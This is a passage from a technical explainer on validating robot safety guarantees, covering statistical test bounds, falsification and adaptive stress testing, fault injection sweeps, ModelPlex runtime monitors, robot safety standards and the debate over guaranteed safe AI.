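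Failures in different runs can also share a cause. Suppose one robot in ten leaves the factory with weak brakes and always hits the wall. An engineer who tests a single robot has a 90 per cent chance of picking a good one, which will pass all 299 runs. Those runs count as only one sample of any fault that varies between robots. Testing ten robots for 30 runs each gives ten samples, but even if every run is clean, this rules out only a share of faulty robots above 26 per cent. The same applies to faults that vary between days, floors or batteries.

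Experience with robot arms suggests that such shared causes are common. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a public testing service with ten robots and reports that the measured success rate can vary from 0 to 100 per cent for the same task, objects and control program. Part of the variation came from the people who set out the objects. Developers testing their own programs learned where the robot tended to succeed and put the objects there. The service now shows testers a reference photograph over the live camera picture, and they move the objects until the two match. This makes the results more repeatable, but the runs sample only the arrangements in the photographs. Yakefu and colleagues also say that effects such as the time of day still link one run to another.

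*AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot arm that tested itself for 24 hours with little human help. Its results stayed within about 10 per cent over the first 350 attempts, so conditions can be fairly stable within a day, but they may not stay that way. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports that control programs performed worse after a laboratory was reorganised, even though the testers had matched the starting positions. For *Gemini Robotics* (2025), testers ran competing programs one after another in random order so that worn motors and changes in lighting affected them equally. This makes the comparison fair, but the success rates still can't be assumed to hold for another robot or room.

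### Tests that don't match the conditions of use

Like a conformal bound, the limit holds only for the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the wall robot always crashes on wet floors, and one test run in 200 is on a wet floor. The robot then has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 clean runs. Even if the limit of 1 per cent is correct for that mix, the robot will crash in 10 per cent of its runs in a building where one run in ten is on a wet floor.

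An engineer can make the tests more representative by drawing the test conditions at random from records of where and when the robot will work. Drawing at random from laboratory conditions is not enough. Akella and colleagues drew obstacle layouts at random from a grid, so their result holds for that grid, but real obstacles don't appear in every layout equally often. Showing separately that the chance of failure on wet floors is at most 1 per cent would take 299 runs without a failure on wet floors alone.

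Vincent and colleagues give versions of their bounds that still hold if the simulator differs from reality by up to a stated amount. For example, if at most 2 per cent of runs in use are of a kind that the tests did not cover, and all of those might fail, a 1 per cent limit on the chance of failure becomes 3 per cent. The 2 per cent is hard to justify because the tests contain no information about it.

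### Changing the controller after seeing the results

If the wall robot hits the wall on run 150 and the engineer lowers α, the 149 clean runs don't count towards the new controller, which must be tested on its own 299 runs. Restarting the count with the same controller until it passes isn't valid evidence either, because a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row if the team keeps restarting. This takes about 1,900 runs on average.

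The same problem arises when a team stops testing because the results look good. Chen and Weng point out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. With their betting method, the team can check the results after every run and stop at any time, but it can't change the controller partway through.

Choosing among several controllers also weakens the guarantee. If a team tests ten unsafe controllers with 299 runs each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single controller. Vincent and colleagues use a simulated robot hand to show that a correction is needed. A simple correction divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of controllers, which for ten controllers raises the requirement from 299 to 528 runs each without a failure. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers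 for each robot, but they later ran the two final controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios, which removes most of the doubt about the simulated result.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends that physical trials after a revision cover the conditions that caused the failure, the tasks that worked before and the normal variation in use. It also warns against revising the controller when the hardware is at fault. If a camera mount has come loose, the team should repair and recalibrate it, because a controller trained to compensate for the loose mount may fail once someone tightens it.

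## Searching for the conditions under which the guarantee breaks

Random test runs rarely combine several bad conditions. Suppose the wall robot fails only when delay, sensor error and loss of braking are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the three vary independently, this happens in one run in 1,000, and there is a 74 per cent chance that 299 random runs will all miss the failure. An engineer who sets all three to their worst values finds it in one run.

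Even a serious error in the model may cause failures only near the edge of the approved operating range. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, simulated a car that has to brake behind another. They took a set of starting conditions that is safe if the car brakes at 8 m/s², then let it brake at only 3 m/s². Only about 0.85 per cent of the starts led to a collision, and these lay in a thin strip along the boundary of the set. A test of 100 random starts would have a 43 per cent chance of finding no collisions.

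A directed search uses the results so far to choose the next run. Dietrich and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts which starting conditions will lead to failure. They usually tested next where the prediction was uncertain and close to the predicted boundary between success and failure. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a paper from a company that makes testing software, describes a simpler method for robot arms. The method spreads 20,000 simulated runs evenly over the conditions, then adds 10,000 where between 30 and 70 per cent of runs succeed. To test a safety guarantee, the second stage should instead focus on where failures first appear, because that is the boundary that matters.

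### Making the conditions worse on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately adding errors to a working system. To test a safety margin this way, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. List the quantities that the proof limits, such as delay, sensor noise, payload, friction and actuator strength, and write down the value at which the calculation predicts failure for each.
2. Start the robot in the hardest state that the filter permits.
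3. Raise one quantity in small steps, with the others at their normal values, and record the smallest barrier value in each run.
4. Raise the quantities in pairs, then all together.
5. Compare the points at which the barrier value falls below zero with the predictions.

A test has to inject each error where it would arise on the robot. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) adds friction errors to a simulated arm's joint torques and gear play to its joint positions. It also increases several errors together, because they occur together when a robot is worn, warming up or heavily loaded. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) changes actuator gains and joint constraints, since noise on the commands alone doesn't reproduce a broken motor. For sensor signals, *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) offers four basic faults in a racing car's software: a delay,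 a constant offset, a multiplier and random noise.

For the wall robot with α = 2, the calculated limit on the delay is 1/(eα), or 0.184 seconds. With no other errors and a start at 2 m/s from one metre, a delay sweep should give these results:

| Total delay (s) | Smallest barrier value (mm) | Time until the robot reaches the wall (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | above 0 | never |
| 0.19 | −0.006 | 2.1 |
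| 0.20 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.21 | −3.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 | −9.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | −41 | 0.7 |

The failure begins at the calculated delay, but at first it is too small to see. If the engineer can measure position only to the nearest centimetre, the robot seems to fail at a delay of about 0.22 seconds, and the calculated limit seems to have a 20 per cent margin when it has none. A run that lasts one second also misses the failure at a delay of 0.20 seconds. Comparing the whole column of barrier values with the calculated column is safer than looking for the first visible collision.

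Suppose instead that the robot goes past the wall with a delay of 0.15 seconds. That is below the predicted limit of 0.184 seconds, so the analysis is wrong, provided that the engineer injected the intended fault. The likely cause is a lag that the calculation left out. A lag of 0.05 seconds lowers the limit on the delay to 0.126 seconds, and a lag of 0.1 seconds lowers it to 0.047. With a lag of 0.125 seconds or more, the robot can't tolerate any delay.

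If the robot stays safe far outside the limit, the test shows how conservative the margin is. For example, a speed sweep could show that the wall robot can stop from 1.31 m/s at one metre, although the summed margin allows only 1.10 m/s. A sweep of one quantity doesn't justify raising the limit, because the robot may need the unused margin when the other errors are also at their worst.

The engineer also has to check which fault the robot actually received. *Alpha* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by language models, requested sensor delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. The simulator had not stored enough past observations to supply them, so all three settings produced the same position error of 2.5 cm. Anyone who read only the requested values would conclude that nearly tripling the delay made no difference. On hardware, it is easy to underestimate the delay because the injected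 delay adds to the robot's own. For example, if a robot already has a delay of 0.07 seconds and the engineer injects 0.12 seconds, the total is 0.19 seconds.

### Falsification

Testing every combination of five quantities at ten levels each takes 100,000 runs. Falsification instead uses an automated search for one run that breaks a stated requirement. The search needs a score that measures how close each run came to failure. For a robot with a barrier function, the function's smallest value during the run can serve as this score.

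*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score, called the robustness value, is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. The search chooses ten numbers, seven for the throttle over the run and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a score of −0.2, so that run is a counterexample. The first run also exceeded 120, but only after the 20 seconds, so it met the requirement as written.

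One common search method is simulated annealing, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe among many others. For the wall robot it works like this:

1. Pick a delay, a lag, a sensor error and a braking rate within their limits, simulate the run and record the smallest distance to the wall.
2. Change the values slightly at random and simulate again.
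3. If the robot hits the wall, stop and report the values.
4. If the smallest distance has shrunk, keep the new values. If it has grown, keep them anyway with probability e^(−β × increase), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of runs is used up.

With β = 100 per metre, the search accepts 37 per cent of changes that add one centimetre of clearance, but less than 1 per cent of those that add five centimetres. Accepting some of these changes lets the search leave a region where every small change adds clearance even though a failure lies further away.

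Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead let a language model propose each new run. The model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the earlier results and the moment when each run came closest to failure. On a standard set of 21 requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average than any of the existing tools for 14. For six, it typically found a counterexample on the first attempt. Some of these successes may reflect easy problems, since full throttle is an obvious way to make a car go too fast. Obvious extremes are therefore worth testing before starting a long search.

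### Adaptive stress testing

If a search can choose any disturbance, it can nearly always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) treat the environment as an opponent that learns by trial and error. At each time step, the opponent chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward, so less likely disturbances give a lower reward. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty proportional to how far the system stayed from failure if it doesn't.

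Suppose the wall robot's sensor errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm at each step, and that it would hit the wall after either ten consecutive 2 cm errors in the same direction or a single 9 cm error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the run of ten small errors is about 170 times more likely. The search would report that run, and the engineer would learn that modest errors in the same direction are the greater danger.

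The search builds a tree of disturbance sequences. At each point, it follows the branch with the highest score, which is the average reward so far plus a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new point, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update the averages along the path. The simulator can be a black box, as long as it can replay a sequence of random numbers.

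Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their search started from 100 situations with two aircraft and found 18 near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. Most of the failures had several causes, and timing often mattered more than extreme values. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the warning and the pilot's response. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each quantity could miss such a case.

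*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. When the reward was changed to include knowledge about driving, the search found a wider range of failures. For a robot with a stated guarantee, the engineer should also confine the disturbances to the limits in the proof. A collision with a pedestrian who runs faster than the assumed maximum may be worth knowing about, but it does not show that the proof is wrong.

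### When the search finds nothing

In the other 82 aircraft situations, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say that either none was reachable or the search missed it. The same is true of any falsification tool. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either, because its runs are not a random sample of normal use. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which explains the work of Dietrich and colleagues for a general audience, warns that saying "we tested a lot" can be misleading when failures are rare.

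A search that finds no failure is stronger evidence of safety if the engineer can show that it would have found one. The engineer can check this by planting a failure. For the wall robot, this could mean secretly raising α from 2 to 3, which lowers the limit on the delay to 0.12 seconds, and seeing whether the search finds the collision within its usual budget. The engineer can also check coverage by measuring the largest region of conditions that contains no test, a measure from the survey by Corso and colleagues. With 20 evenly spaced delays from 0 to 0.19 seconds, the largest gap is 10 milliseconds, but if the same 20 runs are spread over five quantities, most combinations are far from any test.

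Directed runs can support a claim about the failure rate if each result is weighted correctly. If the search tries risky starts ten times as often as they occur in use, each failure from those starts counts as a tenth of one. Dietrich and colleagues also draw some samples from normal conditions, which limits the weight any single result can receive. The benefit depends on how well the search has located the failures. For a simulated quadrotor, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38 per cent with weighting and 1.43 per cent without, so the extra work barely lowered the limit.

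### Humanoid safety filters under noise and delay

Ghosh, Sow and Zhang injected faults into the SPARK toolkit in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (May 2026). A simulated Unitree G1 had to reach goals with its arms while avoiding stationary obstacles. They compared a control barrier function filter (CBF) with several older designs. The potential field method (PFM) pushes the robot away from obstacles, the sliding mode algorithm (SMA) reacts as the robot approaches the safety boundary, and the safe set algorithm (SSA) corrects the command once the robot reaches that boundary. SSS is a variant of SSA whose correction grows with the size of the violation. They also tested versions of SSA and SSS with slack variables.

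They counted collision steps, the simulation steps in which any part of the robot overlapped an obstacle. More obstacles changed both the totals and the order:

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Three of the five filters did better with 30 obstacles than with 15. A more crowded space is unlikely to be safer, so chance differences in where the obstacles stood may explain much of the table. The measure also counts one contact of 100 steps the same as 100 contacts of one step each.

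The noise test added random errors to the distances between robot and obstacles just before the filter used them, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10. The delay test gave the filter distances up to ten simulation steps old. The simulated world stayed unchanged in both tests. PFM deteriorated sharply under low and medium noise, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable and SSA remained comparatively safe. The filters performed more similarly with delayed distances, but PFM had the fewest collision steps and SSA had the most at the longest delay.

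Ghosh and colleagues give no cause for the change in order. One plausible explanation is that PFM turns distances directly into a push, so noise passes straight into the command, while SSA intervenes only at the boundary, so outdated distance readings make it react too late. Noise may help SSA, because the smallest of many noisy distances is usually shorter than the true smallest distance, which makes the filter act early. A record of when each filter first intervened would help test this explanation.

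The delay test was mild because the obstacles were stationary, so the measured distances went out of date only when the robot moved. Ghosh and colleagues also describe the results as preliminary and limited to one task. Some runs produced repeated reports that the filter had no solution, but the team did not count them. Such a simulation also cannot show whether motor lag, limited torque or a loss of balance would change the order again on a real G1. Simulation can still reveal real problems. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) produced collisions in robots using SPARK's filters, both in simulation and on a physical G1, and their directed search found more failures than a random one.

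### From simulation to full operation

Each stage of testing should add one kind of reality, so that a new failure has few possible causes. For a wall robot whose margin allows for 0.25 seconds of delay, the stages and pass criteria might be:

| Stage | What it adds | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the reduced model | The calculation in software | With α = 2, the delay sweep first fails between 0.18 and 0.19 s |
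| Simulation of the full model | Lag, limited braking, sensor error | No negative barrier value within the stated limits, in the sweeps or in a search of 5,000 runs |
| Hardware in the loop | The robot's own computer, with simulated motion | The time from sensor data to command never exceeds its share of the 0.25 s |
| Tethered robot | Motors, brakes, floor and sensors | The robot never crosses a line that stands in for the wall, and every stop lies within the model's range |
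| Full operation | Real obstacles and users | No collision in a number of runs fixed beforehand |

The first criterion tests the simulator. If the simulated controller updates every 20 milliseconds, the failure should come slightly earlier, between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds, so the engineer should adjust the criterion before running the sweep.

Success in one simulator may be weak evidence of success in another. Kim reports that the same trained control program succeeded in almost 98 per cent of runs in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in a second. All seven learned programs that Kim tried failed every scenario in the second simulator, so a mismatch in the test set-up may be part of the cause.

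In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the robot's real computer runs the real software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and carries out the commands. This exposes late cycles and overloaded processors without risking the robot. *FaultGene* (2026) tests self-driving software this way, with delayed sensor data, misaligned sensors and flipped bits in the processors. Beyond a certain delay, the perception software treats the data as missing. Past that point, a delay sweep tests the response to lost data, so the results on either side need separate analysis.

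On the tethered robot, the engineer can raise the delay past the predicted limit and measure how far the robot crosses the boundary. The tether should stay slack in normal motion, because a taut tether helps the robot brake. A drone's tether also adds weight, so passing a tethered test doesn't show that the drone has the same margin without the tether.

The team should write down the criteria, the ranges and the number of runs before the first test. Kim's criteria, for example, require a program to meet five thresholds at once, one of which is zero collisions. Without fixed criteria, the team might call a barrier value of −3 mm a pass because nothing touched the wall. If the tethered robot fails after the simulated one has passed, the simulation is missing an effect. The engineer should find it, add it to the full model and check that the simulated robot now fails in the same way. The engineer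 should then change the filter and start again from the first stage that the change affects.

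## Stating the claim and monitoring its assumptions in use

A team can test a robot thoroughly and still describe it with a claim that the evidence doesn't support, such as "provably collision-free." That claim leaves out the conditions under which the proof applies, and it can't be true of any robot, because a person can walk into one that is standing still.

### A claim with limits

The claim has to specify which safety property it covers. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish two such properties for wheeled robots. Passive safety means the robot touches nothing while it is moving. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave a moving obstacle enough room to stop. A robot that halts right in front of a forklift truck can be passively safe and still cause a collision.

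Suppose the wall robot commands a full stop as soon as its sensor reads 1 m or less. A defensible claim, with invented test figures, might be:

> Wall robot B with software version 2.3 does not touch a stationary wall while moving forwards at up to 1 m/s with a payload of up to 20 kg, provided that every limit below holds.

| Limit | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Delay plus lag | at most 0.5 s | Measured: longest of 60 timed stops |
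| Braking | at least 1.5 m/s² | Measured: lowest of 60 stops with 20 kg, a hot motor and a low battery |
| Sensor overestimate | at most 5 cm | Measured: largest of 60 comparisons with a tape measure, on painted walls |
| Floor | level, friction coefficient at least 0.2 | Assumed |
| Detection | the sensor detects the wall before it is 1 m away | Assumed; glass walls excluded |
| Distance needed to stop, if all of the above hold | at most 88 cm | Proved |

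The last row adds 50 cm for delay and lag, 33 cm for braking and 5 cm for the sensor. The word "provably" applies only to this row because it is the only one supported by a proof. The measured rows include the number of tests because a later result can exceed a measured maximum.

Results from complete runs belong in a separate sentence, such as "The robot completed 299 test runs without contact, which rules out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence under the test conditions". These runs can reveal causes of failure missing from the table, and the proof covers combinations of errors that were not tested.

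The floor assumption is the weakest row in the table, because wet mopping can invalidate it. The team could test the floors on the robot's route, restrict the claim to those floors, or have the robot check for slipping. Lopes and colleagues say the safety of their model car depends on a similar list: commands the car can carry out, accurate and recent state estimates, and a filter problem that has a solution. They would need a limit for each item to turn that list into a claim.

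### Simple monitors

Stated limits help only if violations are detected. A runtime monitor checks the assumptions during operation and hands control to a backup controller when a check fails. For the wall robot, the backup controller brings the robot to a full stop.

| Problem | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Late messages | The newest reading is older than the limit | An old camera image with a new time stamp |
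| Implausible position | The reading has changed by more than the robot could have moved, plus the sensor error at both ends | Slow drift |
| Tracking error | Measured speed differs too much from the speed that the lag model predicts | A slide in which the wheels slow down as expected |
| Saturation | A command stays at the actuator's limit, or the filter uses its slack variable | A weak brake that the robot has not used yet |

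The tracking check needs the lag model because the velocity of a robot that is working properly can still differ a lot from the raw command. In the earlier lag example the difference reached 0.64 m/s, so a monitor with a lower threshold would raise an alarm on every approach.

Lopes and colleagues propose a monitor that requests a stop when the car's position data are stale or implausible. They plan to test it in simulation with delayed camera images, and on the car only after checking a conservative stopping distance.

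### ModelPlex

ModelPlex derives runtime checks from the same model that the safety proof uses, whereas an engineer who writes them by hand can forget an assumption. The engineer first writes the robot as a hybrid program and proves that every run from the permitted starting states is safe. During operation, the monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of rules for self-driving cars, explains that if such a run exists, the safety proof also covers the later state.

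A theorem prover does the hard work beforehand and reduces the question to arithmetic. Suppose the model of the braking wall robot has a constant deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s² and a measurement at least every tenth of a second. Let d and v be the measured distance and speed, and d⁺ and v⁺ the values t seconds later. While the robot is still moving, the check is

t ≤ 0.1, v⁺ ≤ v − 1.5t, and d⁺ = d − t(v + v⁺)/2

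Under the model, a robot braking from 1 m/s must slow to 0.85 m/s or less after a tenth of a second. If it has only slowed to 0.9 m/s, its brakes are delivering 1 m/s². The model doesn't allow braking this weak, so the monitor raises the alarm.

ModelPlex can also check a controller's decision before it reaches the motors. This resembles Simplex, an older design in which a trusted controller takes over from an unverified one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in that its monitors are proved correct and also check the physical part of the model.

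Real measurements never satisfy the equation for d⁺ exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extended the method to sensor and actuator errors. With a sensor error of up to 5 cm, the monitor accepts two successive readings if some true distance within 5 cm of the first could lead to one within 5 cm of the second. Because this check is more lenient, the proof has to show that the controller is safe for every true distance within 5 cm of its reading. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five case studies, including one on robot collision avoidance that they did not simulate.

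If the robot starts in a state covered by the proof and every check has passed, the main theorem guarantees that it was still in a covered state at the latest measurement and will stay safe as long as it keeps behaving like the model. The theorem does not guarantee that this behavior will continue, even for the next tenth of a second.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove results about recovery. If the monitor rejects a command before it reaches the motors, a fallback command can replace it and the robot stays safe. If the check fails on the robot's measured motion, the guarantee is weaker. It covers a fallback that acts from the start of the failed step, followed by motion that matches the model again. A real robot can't return to the start of the step, and the motion of one with failing brakes won't match the model afterwards, so the designer has to leave extra room for both.

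### Drift and shared sensors

A check that compares only consecutive readings can miss errors that build up slowly. Suppose the wall robot is standing still and its sensor reads 100, 104, 108 and then 112 cm. The check accepts all of these readings because each is within 10 cm of the one before. Mitsch and Platzer show that the deviation such a check can miss grows with every step. With a 5 cm sensor error, their bound reaches 2.1 m after 20 steps.

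Their remedy is to carry the range of possible true distances forward from one reading to the next. The first reading allows 95 to 105 cm, the second narrows this to 99 to 105 cm, and the third to 103 to 105 cm. The fourth allows 107 to 117 cm, which doesn't overlap with the remaining range, so the monitor raises the alarm.

A monitor can't detect a sensor that always reads 20 cm too long by checking past readings, because they all agree with one another and with the robot's motion. The robot in the claim would hit the wall at 0.3 m/s without an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensors stay within their stated error, and leave fault detection to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors. A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller can't test that assumption. Testing it requires a separate sensor that fails for different reasons, such as the contact switches that Amazon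 had removed from its delivery drones.

### An alarm in time

In ordinary software, a monitor can check the critical property directly and halt the program when that property fails. Mitsch and Platzer call this approach fundamentally flawed for physical machines, because nobody can reverse time and try something else. Their example is a rule that a car must keep at least one foot from other cars. If the wall robot's monitor waited until the sensor read one foot (about 30 cm), the robot would hit the wall at its full 1 m/s, because it travels 50 cm before its brakes take hold.

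The alarm has to come while the robot still has room to stop, counting the distance it travels while the monitor decides. The robot in the claim needs 88 cm of its 1 m to stop, which leaves 12 cm, or just under 0.12 seconds at 1 m/s. Suppose the team sets the monitor to wait 0.15 seconds after a message is due, so that one lost message doesn't stop the robot. If the sensor fails just before the robot reaches the 1 m line, the robot needs up to 1.03 m to stop and can hit the wall. Moving the line to 1.04 m solves the problem.

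Stricter checks give earlier alarms but more false ones. If the monitor runs 20 times a second and a healthy robot fails one check in 100,000, the robot stops unnecessarily about every 83 minutes, and operators may then switch the monitor off.

For some faults, any alarm raised during the emergency comes too late to prevent a collision. If the brakes have weakened to 1 m/s², the ModelPlex check detects this within a tenth of a second of braking, but the backup controller only applies full braking, which the robot is already doing. In the worst case the robot hits the wall at 0.3 m/s. If the monitor had measured the brakes during an earlier, ordinary stop, lowering the top speed from 1 to 0.96 m/s would have prevented the collision. A short brake test at the start of each shift may therefore be more useful than a faster monitor.

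### What standards and rules require

ISO (2025) describes the scope of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, as safe design, risk reduction and information for use. The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so compliance is weak evidence that a finished installation is safe. Validation centres on safety functions, such as a protective stop. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, assesses these under ISO 10218, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. A common grade in ISO 13849, level d, allows less than one dangerous failure of the control system per million hours. Showing this by test runs alone would take about three million hours without a failure, which is impractical, so engineers calculate it from component failure rates and the structure of the circuit. The calculation doesn't show whether the robot stops early enough, which a barrier function addresses.

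Existing safety standards don't fully cover robots that balance actively. According to the proposal BSI published for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard is meant for legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. Cutting the power is not a safe backup for such robots, because the robot may fall on someone.

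| Document | Subject | Latest status found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft; unpublished in September |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft in approval; unpublished in September |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft in June |
| ISO 18646-5 | Locomotion tests for legged robots | Final draft registered in February |
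| ANSI/A3 R15.08-3 | Users' duties for industrial mobile robots | Published |

The September entries come from Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a trade guide and reports no publication date for ISO 25785-1. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from a company in the working group, describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025, so publication before mid-2028 would be ahead of schedule. Manufacturers can't use the locomotion tests as a substitute, because ISO states that they are not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. The new third part of the American ANSI standard is useful for wording claims because it covers the specific environment in which a customer uses the robot.

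The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), by INRS, the French institute for safety at work, lists new requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for cybersecurity. The regulation will therefore apply before buyers have a standard for walking humanoids. In *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), INRS already warns that manufacturers declare some machines on the market compliant although the technology has not fully matured.

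China is moving faster. It approved six national standards for humanoids in October 2026, including one on perception, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, including some for test methods.

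### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier proves a limit on how likely the system is to violate the specification. The wall robot has small-scale versions of all three: the equations of motion, the condition d ≥ 0 and the barrier proof.

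Critics focus on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that engineers verified properties of the Perseverance Mars lander's software but proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson adds that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, come with no guarantee that they won't crash.

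Proponents accept that a proof concerns a model, but their best reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that it only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that its range of predictions includes whatever really happens. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Reachset conformance is based on the same idea. The paper also recommends a runtime monitor and a backup controller in case the model is wrong, and points out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

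A guarantee with conditions needs something to check those conditions, and ModelPlex was built to do this. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore makes a weak point in saying that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The commenter also calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful, and this objection is much more serious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities. For the wall robot, that could mean a person who may walk towards it at up to 1.6 m/s at any moment. This model is easy to understand and check, but under the summed margin a robot one metre from the person would have to nearly stop, and the model still leaves out people who run.

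*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is sound, but long periods of operation require a very small ε. At 20 steps a second, guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance of staying safe for one hour requires an ε of about one in seven million. Testing whether ε is that small would take about 21 million independent steps without an error, and neighbouring steps are not independent.

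The proponents also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. That may be true, but people may not be able to inspect a model inside an AI. The position paper itself puts trained black-box simulators at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, well below models that experts have fully audited. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that learned world models may omit friction, actuator limits and communication delay, so a plan that looks safe in simulation can fail on the robot. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety.

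The critics are right that the model's fidelity to the robot remains unproved, and the replies don't solve that problem. But the critics' argument is strongest against broad claims. For one robot, one floor and one kind of obstacle, engineers can measure most of the limits and monitor many of them. A commenter on Dickson's essay makes a similar point about biology, saying that the proposal was to build DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is far narrower than proving that any given DNA is harmless.

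A large practical test of the idea on physical systems has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million British programme that had planned a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. ARIA, a government research agency, cancelled that round and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects will be completed. It attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so the decision is not evidence that the world models failed.
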